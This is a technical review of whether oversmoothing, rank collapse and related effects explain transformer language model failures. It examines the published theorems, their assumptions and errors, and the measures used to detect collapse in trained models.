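# Do oversmoothing and rank collapse explain how transformer language models fail?

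## How transformers mix information, and what a collapse explanation has to show

Oversmoothing is the tendency of the vectors inside a neural network to grow more alike from one layer to the next. Rank collapse is the limit of that process, where the vectors become nearly identical. Researchers first applied the idea to networks that process graphs and later to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Some of them use it to explain why these models miscount, lose track of a document or state falsehoods with confidence. Judging such an explanation requires knowing something about how a transformer works and distinguishing between several effects with similar names.

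### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the unfinished sentence "Maria lost her", suppose each word is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises the three vectors in a series of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a token representation. After the last layer, the model normally uses only the representation of the final token, "her", to compute a probability for every possible next token, such as "keys". It can therefore use information from "Maria" or "lost" only if that information has reached the vector for "her" by then. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on this fact.

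Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, a layer multiplies each token representation by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "her", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every available token and divides by the square root of the key's length. The result is one score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The output for token *i* is the average of the values under those weights:

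$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of token *j* for token *i*. If "her" places weight 0.6 on "Maria", 0.3 on "lost" and 0.1 on itself, its output is a blend of the three values in those proportions. The full table of weights, with one row per token, is the attention matrix. Each layer has several units called heads, which compute such blends in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces the model's "effective resolution" and offered multiple heads as a remedy.

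The sums above stop at *j* = *i* because of the causal mask, which sets the weight on all later tokens to zero. "Maria" can draw only on itself, "lost" on itself and "Maria", and "her" on all three tokens. Models that use this mask throughout are called decoder-only and are by far the most common kind of language model.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so attention adjusts a token representation instead of replacing it. A feed-forward layer transforms each token representation separately, so it mixes no information between tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes a token's representation as the sum of its initial vector and everything the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that this sum grows in size with depth, so most decoder-only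 models apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, before every attention and feed-forward step.

### Why repeated averaging makes things alike

In a simplified transformer that only averages, a single number can stand for each token: 12 for "Maria", 6 for "lost" and 0 for "her". If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the numbers become 12, 9 and 6 after one layer, and 12, 10.5 and 9 after two. The gap between the first and last token halves with each layer. Other attention weights would change how fast the gap shrinks, but none could widen it, because an average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs. The numbers for "lost" and "her" move towards 12, the value of "Maria", which stays fixed because "Maria" has no earlier tokens to average with.

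With the skip connection restored, one layer turns 12, 6 and 0 into 24, 15 and 6. The gap between the largest and smallest numbers grows from 12 to 18, but falls from 100% to 75% of the largest number. Whether the tokens have become more alike therefore depends on whether one measures the gap itself or the gap relative to overall size, and published measures differ on this.

The worry about averaging came from graph neural networks, which work on data made of linked nodes, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that each layer of a common type of graph network replaces a node's vector with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' vectors. Much of the networks' success came from this averaging. On the citation network Cora, adding it raised accuracy from 53% to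 71% with one layer and from 56% to 80% with two. But Li and colleagues also proved that repeating the averaging endlessly brings every node in a connected part of the graph to the same value, or, in the variant these networks use, to values that differ only with the number of links a node has. They tested an untrained network on the social ties among 34 members of a karate club that had split into two factions. It separated the factions fairly well after two rounds of averaging but blurred them together after more.

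So some averaging improves predictions, but too much makes them worse. *Not too little, not too much* (2022) later proved that, for certain random graphs, smoothing helps before oversmoothing sets in.

A transformer can be treated as a graph in which each token is a node linked to all the tokens it may draw on. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) develops this comparison at length and likens the mixing to paints swirling together until only one colour is left. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that attention by itself drives the matrix of token representations towards a rank-one matrix with identical rows, and does so extremely fast as layers accumulate.

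### Six effects with overlapping names

Oversmoothing and rank collapse concern depth. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) subtract the average token representation from every token representation, and define rank collapse as the size of this deviation from the mean falling below some small threshold. They remark in a footnote that the name is a poor one, since the matrix of representations can keep full rank however small the deviation becomes.

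In representational collapse, the representations of two different inputs converge as the inputs get longer, rather than those of tokens within one input. In their 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues compared a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. They proved that the two final-token representations become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that information about position fades with distance. Computers store these vectors at limited precision, so at some length rounding erases the difference and the model cannot answer the two inputs differently. The 2025 paper by Barbero and colleagues proves that rank collapse implies representational collapse, but that the converse is false. Showing that two long prompts have become indistinguishable therefore doesn't establish rank collapse.

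Attention dispersion also comes with length, but it happens inside a single softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the scores stay within a fixed range, the weight on any one token must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens *n* grows. A wider range delays this effect. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, had an average range of 5.69. A head with that range can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of those tokens. The widest range was 14.78, which would still let a head put nearly all its weight on one token.

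Over-squashing concerns the paths that information takes from each input token to the final representation. In a three-layer model with a causal mask, information from "Maria" can reach the final representation of "her" by six routes, information from "lost" by three, and the original content of "her" by one. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues derived a bound on the final token's sensitivity to each input token. The bound adds up these routes, weighting each by the attention along it. Early tokens have an initial advantage because they have more routes, though learned attention weights can offset it.

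An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention without carrying relevant meaning. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B processes a typical prompt, nearly 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow the mixing of tokens, which would make them a defence against collapse rather than a symptom of it.

| Effect | Grows with | What it would do to the output |
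|---|---|---|
| Oversmoothing | Depth | The model confuses items in the input that it should keep apart |
| Rank collapse | Depth, in the limit | Predictions become nearly the same at every position |
| Representational collapse | Input length | Two different long inputs get the same answer |
| Attention dispersion | Number of tokens in the softmax | The relevant token contributes little, and the answer reflects a blend of the context |
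| Over-squashing | Arrangement of paths | Changing certain input tokens leaves the answer as it was |
| Attention sink | Model size and length of training texts | Little by itself, if the sink's value vector is small |

Papers use these names inconsistently, so a paper's definition is a safer guide than the term in its title. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) uses "representational collapse" for the depth effect, and Lee treats over-squashing and representation collapse as one thing. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) defines oversmoothing as a special case of rank collapse. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) instead uses "oversmoothing" when tokens become indistinguishable and "rank collapse" when they fall onto a low-dimensional subspace. This last distinction matters in practice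 because tokens can all lie along one line and still be far apart.

### The failures, and four checks on the explanation

These effects are supposed to explain several kinds of failure. Models repeat the same phrase over and over, make simple errors in copying and counting, and lose context, answering as if a passage in the prompt were absent. They also confabulate, giving fluent and confident answers that are false or unsupported, and make errors of reasoning. Other mechanisms can produce simple errors too. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes mistakes in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms within the model that overshadow sound ones, and this explanation doesn't involve collapse. Collapse explanations appeal partly because each failure is easy to pair with a row of the table.

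Four questions separate an explanation from a plausible pairing:

1. Does the setting of the theory match the model?
2. Has anyone measured the effect in that model, on the inputs where it fails?
3. Does the effect predict failure better than a simple baseline, such as the length of the input?
4. Does changing the effect change the failure?

The match of setting is the easiest to check. The rank-one theorem of Dong and colleagues covers attention without skip connections or feed-forward layers, and the same paper finds that skip connections counteract the collapse. Whether the network has been trained also matters. *KiteNorm* (2026) uses a common measure, the average similarity between pairs of token representations, which is defined as an expectation over the random weights a network has before training. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily,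 Long-Range, and more*, point to a graph-network experiment in which oversmoothing appeared only when the weights were frozen at their starting values.

Measurements in trained models are better evidence, but showing that collapse occurs is not enough. *ShiftRAG* (2026) tracked effective rank, a continuous stand-in for rank, through Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that it fell or stayed low in the deeper layers of all four. This pattern describes how the models process text in general, and it cannot explain why a model gets a particular question wrong unless it looks different when the answer is right. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) examined systems that summarise a graph as special tokens for a language model. In every configuration, those tokens were almost the same for different inputs, with cosine similarities of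 0.985 to 0.998, but the systems' scores differed substantially, so the presence of collapse did not determine how well a system performed.

*ParaFormer* (2025) reports that collapse and failure go together in a transformer working on graph data. As the model's depth varied, its accuracy correlated strongly with the average distance between its final vectors, and the paper concludes that oversmoothing is a critical factor in the poor performance of deep transformers. The correlation passes the measurement check, since the distances and accuracies come from the same models, but it does not pass the other two empirical checks. Depth varied throughout, and depth makes a network harder to train for reasons unrelated to averaging, so the number of layers might predict accuracy just as well. For language models, the usual confounder is length, because a longer prompt disperses attention and also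 gives the model more opportunities to make a mistake.

A comparison with a control can make an apparent collapse less striking. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, found that in the small research model Pythia 160M, the eight strongest directions accounted for 88.5% of the variation in distances between keys, which looks like a severe loss of dimension. But the figure was still 81.9% in a control that scrambled the order of the tokens. The gap between the two figures was wider in larger models.

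The remaining test is intervention, and research on graph networks shows why it matters. For years many researchers blamed oversmoothing for the poor accuracy of deep graph networks. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, removed the components of such networks one at a time and found that averaging contributed little to the measured collapse. Most of it came from the other steps in each layer, which shrank all the vectors towards zero and so deprived the network of the gradients it needs for training. With skip connections and batch normalisation, another rescaling step, accuracy held steady at depths of up to 1,024 layers. The researchers also induced the supposed cause directly by giving every node the same starting vector, and graph convolutional networks still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy.

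This does not show that averaging is harmless in transformers. The networks that recovered use an averaging rule that depends on how many neighbours a node has, which let them tell nodes apart again. Graph attention networks, whose weights sum to 1 as a transformer's do, did not recover. Researchers also still disagree about graph networks. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) argues that the training signal is also smoothed as it passes back through the layers, and that this is the main reason deep graph networks are hard to train.

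An intervention also has to separate harmful collapse from other changes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica observe that doubling a graph network's weights raises a standard measure of spread between nodes without changing accuracy, because the nodes are no easier to tell apart. If each class of nodes instead shrinks to its own point, the measure indicates collapse, but the nodes can still be classified. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) deliberately smooths token representations and improves task performance. A skip connection, the most common remedy, changes the gradients as well as the mixing, so an improvement after adding one does not show which of the two caused the problem.

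## Checking whether the collapse theorems apply to a model

Whether a collapse theorem applies to a model depends on details of its architecture and weights. Adding back a single component that the proof left out can completely prevent the collapse the theorem guarantees.

### Attention alone

Besides leaving out skip connections and feed-forward layers, Dong and colleagues assume that every token attends to every other token. Their network has *L* attention layers with *H* heads each. They track the deviation from the mean, or more exactly from whichever single vector leaves the smallest remainder, and write it res(*X*), where *X* is the matrix of token representations. Let $\delta_0$ be the size of this deviation at the start and $\delta_L$ its size after *L* layers. Their main theorem then amounts to:

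$$\delta_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\delta_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

The size of the deviation is the square root of the product of its largest column sum and its largest row sum, both taken over absolute values. The query and key vectors each have $d_{qk}$ entries. In every head of every layer, the size of the combined query and key matrix times the size of the combined value and output matrix must not exceed β. Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential because depth appears in an exponent of an exponent.

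Each layer replaces the bound with *c* times its cube, so the bound shrinks only if $c\,\delta_0^2 < 1$, where $\delta_0$ is the starting deviation. Dong and colleagues give *c* < 1 as the condition for guaranteed convergence, and in the single-head case they add that the starting deviation must be small. With *c* = 0.5 and a starting deviation of 1, the bound drops to 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.0001 over three layers. With the same *c* and a starting deviation of 2, it climbs to 4, 32 and 16,384, which is too high to place a useful limit on the tokens. The tokens might still converge, and in experiments Dong and colleagues saw convergence well outside the guaranteed region. But anyone who cites the theorem for a particular model needs to know both *c* and the starting deviation.

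The proof first splits the network into paths, each made up of one head from every layer. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 12¹², or about 9 trillion, paths. The network's output is the sum of the paths' contributions, plus a constant vector that is the same for every token. Each path multiplies *X* on one side by a chain of attention matrices, which mix tokens, and on the other by a chain of weight matrices, which transform each token separately. A product of matrices whose rows sum to 1 also has rows that sum to 1, so every path averages across tokens. If each path makes the tokens identical, the sum of the paths does too.

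Repeated averaging with a fixed matrix would shrink the deviation by a roughly constant factor per layer. Attention shrinks it faster as the tokens become more alike, because its weights depend on the tokens. Suppose each token is a shared vector plus its own small deviation. Any part of a score that is the same for all keys cancels in the softmax, and any part that depends only on the key is the same in every row of the attention matrix. Only the product of two deviations can make the rows differ, so the differences between rows are about as large as the deviation squared. The layer then multiplies these rows by the deviations, so the limit on the next layer's deviation scales with the cube of the current one. Halving the deviation cuts that limit to an eighth.

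This proof has gaps. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, point out that one step holds only if the deviations change the scores within a row by at most 1 relative to each other. Dong and colleagues confirmed to them that this assumption was missing. Wang and colleagues also give a two-token counterexample to another step, in which a quantity that should be at most 3 equals 4. Adding a factor that grows with the number of tokens would repair that inequality but make the condition for contraction stricter on long inputs. The doubly exponential speed depends on these steps, but other researchers have used different methods to prove the broader conclusion that attention alone makes tokens alike.

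Dong and colleagues also tested the prediction on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model, before and after training, and tracked the deviation relative to the overall size of the representations. Once they removed the skip connections, the deviation fell rapidly in all three. Leaving the feed-forward layers in place did not seem to help, but they warned against reading much into this, because removing the connections gave those layers inputs very different from the ones they were trained on. They expected the deviation to fall more slowly if the altered networks were retrained. The test is good evidence that skip connections matter, but nobody uses these models without them.

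### Skip connections and their strength

With skip connections, a path can bypass any layer, so the 12-by-12 model now has one path that carries the input through unchanged and 144 that pass through a single head. To test how well paths of each length predict on their own, Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks and then computed predictions from paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 in memorising random labels, 0.6 in sorting letters and 0.65 in finding the outer boundary of a set of points. Long paths did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues conclude that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks, even though long paths vastly outnumber short ones.

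Their result for skip connections is much weaker. They proved that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the deviation at or above its starting value at every depth. Their simplest example sets all the value weights to zero, so attention contributes nothing. The result shows that a model with skip connections can avoid collapse, but it doesn't show that any trained model does. Their upper bound for models with skip connections is too loose to be informative, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

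Their result for feed-forward layers has a similar weakness. It multiplies *c* by the largest factor by which such a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A larger factor raises the upper bound on the deviation, which allows slower convergence but doesn't prove it.

Skip connections may also be too weak to prevent collapse. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) argued that tokens still converge when skip connections are present, unless the connections are scaled appropriately, according to *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024). The 2022 analysis assumes that attention is uniform at initialisation, before training has changed the random weights.

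*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) gives equations for how strong a skip connection must be to prevent collapse. Let α be the number that multiplies a layer's input before the layer adds its attention output, and let ρ be the average cosine similarity between tokens, which is 1 when they all point the same way. If attention is uniform and the value weights preserve the typical length of a vector, the equations imply that each attention step multiplies (1 − ρ)/ρ by α²/(1 + α²). An ordinary skip connection has α = 1, so (1 − ρ)/ρ halves at every layer. Tokens that start with an average similarity of 0.01 then reach 0.91 after ten layers, compared with only 0.03 when α = 3. Because the ratio shrinks by the same factor at every layer, a deeper network needs a larger α to keep its tokens distinct.

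This calculation leaves out the feed-forward layers, which add to the collapse at initialisation. In the same theory, a random feed-forward layer with the common ReLU activation turns two perpendicular vectors into two with a cosine similarity of about 0.32. The layer's skip connection then restores part of the difference. Dong and colleagues regard feed-forward layers as counteracting collapse, but whether they do depends on their weights.

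### The scale of the starting weights

Attention starts out nearly uniform only if the query and key weights are small. Giorlandino and Goldt found a sharp threshold by treating each row of the attention matrix like a physical system with random energies. For 1,024 normalised tokens that start out perpendicular to one another, the threshold is a standard deviation of about 3.7 in the attention scores. Below it, each token attends to all the others almost equally, and a single attention layer without a skip connection makes all the outputs point in the same direction. Above it, each token attends to only a handful of others, determined by the random weights. Giorlandino and Goldt call this second state entropy collapse, and skip connections cannot prevent it. The threshold is exact only for infinitely wide networks and infinitely long inputs, and in practice the change begins at around half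 the predicted value.

According to the theory, a model should therefore have small query and key weights and strong skip connections. To test the theory, the researchers trained 60-layer BERT-style models on simple children's stories, using two starting configurations from each region of their diagram. The models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train, so the experiment passes the intervention check.

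But the outcome was a failure to learn. A language model that writes fluently has already been trained successfully, so this result cannot explain why it miscounts the words in a sentence. The equations also assume the regular geometry of random vectors, which training disturbs from the first update.

Decoder-only models need a further adjustment because the first tokens in a text can attend to very few others and so do not follow the equations. Giorlandino and Goldt conclude that collapse in these models can appear only among tokens late in a long sequence. An average over all tokens could hide it.

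### Causal masks and layer normalisation

The proof by Dong and colleagues does not work for decoder-only models at all. It needs the rows of the attention matrix to become identical when the scores do, but under a causal mask each token averages over a different set of tokens, so the rows differ even when every score is the same. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved a slower form of collapse that does cover such masks. Their theorem requires at least one token whose information can reach every other token, directly or over several layers. Under a causal mask the first token meets this requirement. If the query and key weights stay bounded, and so do the products of the value matrices, the deviation after *t* layers of attention alone is at most

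$$C\,(1-\epsilon^{r})^{t/r}$$

where *C* is a constant, ε is a lower limit on the attention weights that the mask allows, and *r* is the number of steps from the source token to the furthest token.

The theorem guarantees eventual collapse, but its bound may be too weak to matter at realistic depths. Under a causal mask, *r* is 1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the last token divides its attention among all of them, so ε can be no larger than 0.001. Over 32 layers, the bound therefore falls by at most about 3%. Actual convergence could be much faster, but the theorem does not show that it is.

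Masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens slow the collapse further. If each token sees only itself and the one before it, information from the first token needs 127 layers to reach the 128th. Wu and colleagues compared four masks on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, using networks built from BERT's attention layers. Without the other components, the deviation went to zero under all four masks, but more slowly under the local ones. Some language models, including Mistral 7B, use a similar sliding window, though a much wider one.

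The effect of layer normalisation on collapse has been harder to settle. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role, because its rescaling could be absorbed into a layer's weight matrix. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. Normalisation divides each token by that token's own size, which a weight matrix cannot do because it applies the same transformation to every token.

The effect of normalisation depends on the value matrices. If they only rotate or reflect vectors, and no two tokens start out pointing in opposing directions, Wu and colleagues prove that normalised tokens still converge under a causal mask. Other value matrices can keep tokens apart. For example, suppose the first token is at (0, 1), the second is at (−0.5, −0.87), and the second attends equally to both, which gives an average of (−0.25, 0.07). A value matrix that adds twice the first coordinate to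 the second changes this to (−0.25, −0.43), and rescaling it to length 1 returns the token to (−0.5, −0.87). The first token also stays in place, so the two remain far apart at any depth. Without normalisation, the second token would drift towards the first until they matched.

Wu and colleagues extended this example to show that suitable weights allow end states of every rank from one to full, and that a substantial set of inputs avoids rank one. Like the guarantee for skip connections, this proves what is possible. In their experiments, normalisation alone kept the deviation well above zero in networks with random weights, and normalisation combined with the other components did so in pretrained networks.

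The more recent *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) appears to contradict them. It argues that layer normalisation neither causes nor prevents collapse because it preserves rank exactly, and that skip connections block collapse in nearly all cases. The claim about normalisation holds for ordinary matrix rank, under mild conditions and without a learned offset, because multiplying each token by its own non-zero number cannot change that rank. Cirrincione also makes the claim for affine rank, the dimension of the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains all the tokens, but it fails there in simple cases. For example, three tokens on a line that misses the origin will generally no longer lie on one line after each is rescaled to the same length.

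The larger difficulty, as Barbero and colleagues noted, is that a matrix can keep full rank however close its tokens are to each other. Tokens at (1, 0) and (1, 0.000001) form a matrix of rank two, yet a model would have difficulty distinguishing them. Normalisation can preserve the rank at every layer and still change how close together the tokens end up, so the results of Wu and colleagues still hold.

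Cirrincione's theorem about skip connections holds that, for almost every input without full rank, adding the attention output raises the rank. The most important exception is an input whose tokens are all identical. Every weighted average of them is the same vector, so they remain identical after the skip connection adds that vector to each token. In the proof, such exceptions are negligible because they have zero volume in the space of all possible inputs. But inputs without full rank also have zero volume in that space, so the argument does not establish that the exceptions are rare among them. The paper gives a reason to expect that trained models seldom reach a rank of exactly one, but it does not show that their tokens stay usefully distinct.

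### Value weights and whether smoothing is inevitable

Wang and colleagues, who studied models that process images as sequences of patches, make the strongest claim for collapse in complete transformers. They describe attention as a low-pass filter, which in signal processing removes rapid variation and keeps the slow trend. In their definition, the filter keeps the mean of the tokens and removes the deviation from it. They prove that applying any softmax attention matrix repeatedly drives the ratio of deviation to mean to zero. The proof relies on every weight being positive and every row summing to 1. Such a matrix leaves identical tokens unchanged and shrinks every other pattern in the long run. A causal mask puts zeros in the matrix, so decoder-only models need the theorem of Wu and colleagues instead.

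A two-token case shows the filter at work:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the numbers 10 and 6 represent two tokens. One layer turns them into 9.2 and 6.8. The mean stays at 8, but the difference shrinks from 4 to 2.4, which is 0.6 times its original size. After ten such layers, about 0.6% of the original difference is left.

Wang and colleagues then consider multiple heads, skip connections and feed-forward layers. They find that these slow the process, but still conclude that it is "inevitable that high-frequency components are continuously diluted" as a model gets deeper. Their calculations do not support a conclusion that strong. They derive an upper limit on the deviation for each component, and with a skip connection that limit grows from layer to layer. The deviation could rise, fall or stay the same under a growing limit. Even for attention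 alone, their formula guarantees a smaller deviation only if the value matrix shrinks vectors, and such a matrix may shrink the mean just as much.

Dovonon and colleagues answered this claim directly by including the value weights in the calculation. In the two-token case, let a layer multiply the attention output by a number *h* before the skip connection adds the input back. The mean is then multiplied by 1 + *h* and the difference by 1 + 0.6*h*, so the difference relative to the mean changes by

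$$\frac{1+0.6h}{1+h}$$

per layer. For *h* = 1 this is 0.8, and the tokens grow more alike. For *h* = −0.5 it is 1.4, and they move apart relative to their mean. The tokens 10 and 6 become 5.4 and 2.6. Their difference has shrunk from 4 to 2.8, but the mean has halved, so the difference has gone from 50% of the mean to 70%. After ten such layers the relative difference is 29 times its original size. In this example the tokens separate for any *h* between −1.25 and 0. Below −1.25 the layer reverses the sign of the mean and again amplifies it more than the difference.

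The general version replaces *h* with the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the value weights with the projection that follows them. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its characteristic directions. Dovonon and colleagues show that a layer with a skip connection multiplies each pattern of tokens by $1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A$, where $\lambda^H$ is an eigenvalue of the weight matrix and $\lambda^A$ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix. The pattern with the largest multiplier eventually dominates. If all the weight eigenvalues are positive, the dominant pattern is the one in which every token is the same. If they all lie between −1 and 0, the tokens stay different but usually end up along a single line, which is rank collapse without oversmoothing. Without a skip connection, the pattern of identical tokens always dominates, which agrees with Dong and colleagues.

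This shows that collapse is not inevitable, but the condition is less reliable for predicting what a given model will do. The theory uses the same attention matrix and weights at every layer, lets the depth go to infinity, leaves out normalisation and feed-forward layers, and assumes that no attention weight is zero. Dovonon and colleagues tested the condition by training models whose weight eigenvalues they confined to one range or the other. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, all three measures of smoothing changed as predicted. On the larger ImageNet, two of the three hardly changed. On text, each setting affected some measures but not others.

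Normalisation may explain part of this, because the predicted effect reverses when normalisation comes before attention and its learned scale weights are negative. The unaltered models that Dovonon and colleagues examined also differed, with some growing smoother with depth and others not.

### Facts to look up before invoking a theorem

- Whether skip connections run around every attention and feed-forward step, and what number multiplies them. Theorems about attention alone do not apply to a model that has them.
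- Which tokens the mask lets each token attend to. If the model uses a sliding window, compare the number of layers with the number of steps information needs to cross the input.
- Where normalisation comes in the layer, and whether any of its learned scale weights are negative.
- The signs and sizes of the eigenvalues of the combined value and projection matrices.
- The number of layers and the typical input length. Put both into the theorem's bound to see whether it forces any noticeable change at that depth.
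- Whether the theorem assumes random weights. If it does, it bears on whether the model could be trained, and says little about the errors of the finished model.

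## Measuring collapse in a trained model

The theorems don't establish what happens in any particular trained model, so explaining a model's failures by collapse requires measuring its token representations. Researchers mainly use three measures: the ratio of deviation to mean, the average cosine similarity between tokens, and the effective rank. All three detect complete collapse. Short of complete collapse, one measure can indicate that the tokens have become more alike while another indicates that they haven't.

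### The three measures

Suppose the rows of a matrix *X* are the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of *n* tokens at one layer, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The deviation ratio compares what remains after subtracting the average with the average itself:

$$r(X) = \frac{\lVert X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top \rVert}$$

Every row of $\mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top$ is the average, and the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is 0 when all tokens are identical and has no upper limit.

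Average pairwise cosine similarity compares only the directions of the tokens and ignores their lengths:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

It is 1 when all tokens point the same way and 0 when they are all perpendicular to one another.

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that the tokens occupy. A singular value decomposition splits *X* into perpendicular directions and assigns each a singular value $\sigma_k$, which measures how far the tokens together extend along it. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

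$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A matrix with five equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of 5. Ordinary rank requires a threshold below which a singular value counts as zero, and Dovonon and colleagues point out that the result is very sensitive to that threshold. Effective rank needs no threshold, but it can never exceed the number of tokens, so a longer text can score higher just because it is longer. Effective rank also depends on which tokens are included. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes it over all the tokens in a batch, so if a batch mixes several inputs, the result can be well above 1 even when the tokens within each input are identical.

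For a fixed number of tokens, a deviation ratio that approaches 0 forces the average cosine towards 1, and an average cosine that approaches 1 forces the effective rank towards 1. Neither implication works in reverse, as some cases with three tokens show:

| Three tokens | Deviation ratio | Average cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same direction, lengths 10, 1 and 1 | 1.06 | 1 | 1 |
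| A shared vector of length 10, plus a separate perpendicular part of length 1 for each token | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| Perpendicular, equal lengths | 1.41 | 0 | 3 |
| Perpendicular, lengths 10, 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.76 |

In the last case the tokens have nothing in common, yet the effective rank is not much higher than for the tokens that share a large vector. The singular values are 10, 1 and 1, so the longest token accounts for 83% of their sum.

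Researchers sometimes switch between measures of collapse without noticing. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) argues that attention in the upper layers of a language model does little because the tokens there are already alike. Its proof infers from an average cosine near 1 that the tokens are nearly identical. The lemma it cites establishes only the converse, and the second row of the table is a counterexample to the inference. The error does little harm in models that normalise each token before attention, since tokens of equal length that point the same way are identical.

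A more serious problem with their evidence is that it relies on a score that compares each token with itself one layer later. A layer can leave its tokens almost unchanged while they all differ from one another. Liu and Liu also found that Llama 3.1 8B averages 60% on six benchmarks without attention in its top eight layers, and 33% without attention in its bottom eight. This shows that the model depends less on attention in its late layers than in its early ones, but not that the late tokens are alike.

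The measures can also give conflicting results in a trained model. Dovonon and colleagues computed how much each type of layer in Crammed BERT, a small language model, changed each measure on average. Attention raised the average cosine by 0.26 and lowered the effective rank by 5.9, both of which suggest smoothing. But it also raised the deviation ratio by 0.99, which suggests the opposite, so a paper that reported only one of these figures could have supported either conclusion.

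### Why the middle layers can have low rank

In many language models, the token representations seem to shrink to a few dimensions in the middle layers and expand again before the output, a pattern called a compression valley. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced it to massive activations, extremely large values in the representations of a few tokens, usually the attention sink. They examined six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The entropy of the representations' singular values dropped at the same layers where the norm of the beginning-of-sequence token's representation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. Three models with 70 to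 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a single prompt.

A short proof explains the link. Let *M* be the squared length of the opening marker's representation and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The square of the largest singular value is the highest total that the tokens' squared projections onto any one direction can reach. Along the marker's own direction, the marker contributes *M* and the other tokens contribute α*R*, where α is the average squared cosine between them and the marker, weighted by their squared lengths. Therefore

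$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The squared singular values sum to *M* + *R*. With *c* = *M*/*R*, the largest makes up at least (*c* + α)/(*c* + 1) of that sum, a fraction that approaches 1 as the marker grows, even if α is zero.

For example, suppose 1,000 tokens are all perpendicular, one with length 1,000 and the rest with length 1. The long token's direction accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues square the singular values before computing the entropy, and the exponential of their entropy would be about 1.01. The effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values, would be 63. Without the long token, both would be 999. Results from the two formulas are therefore not comparable, and readers can't learn much about the 999 ordinary tokens from either.

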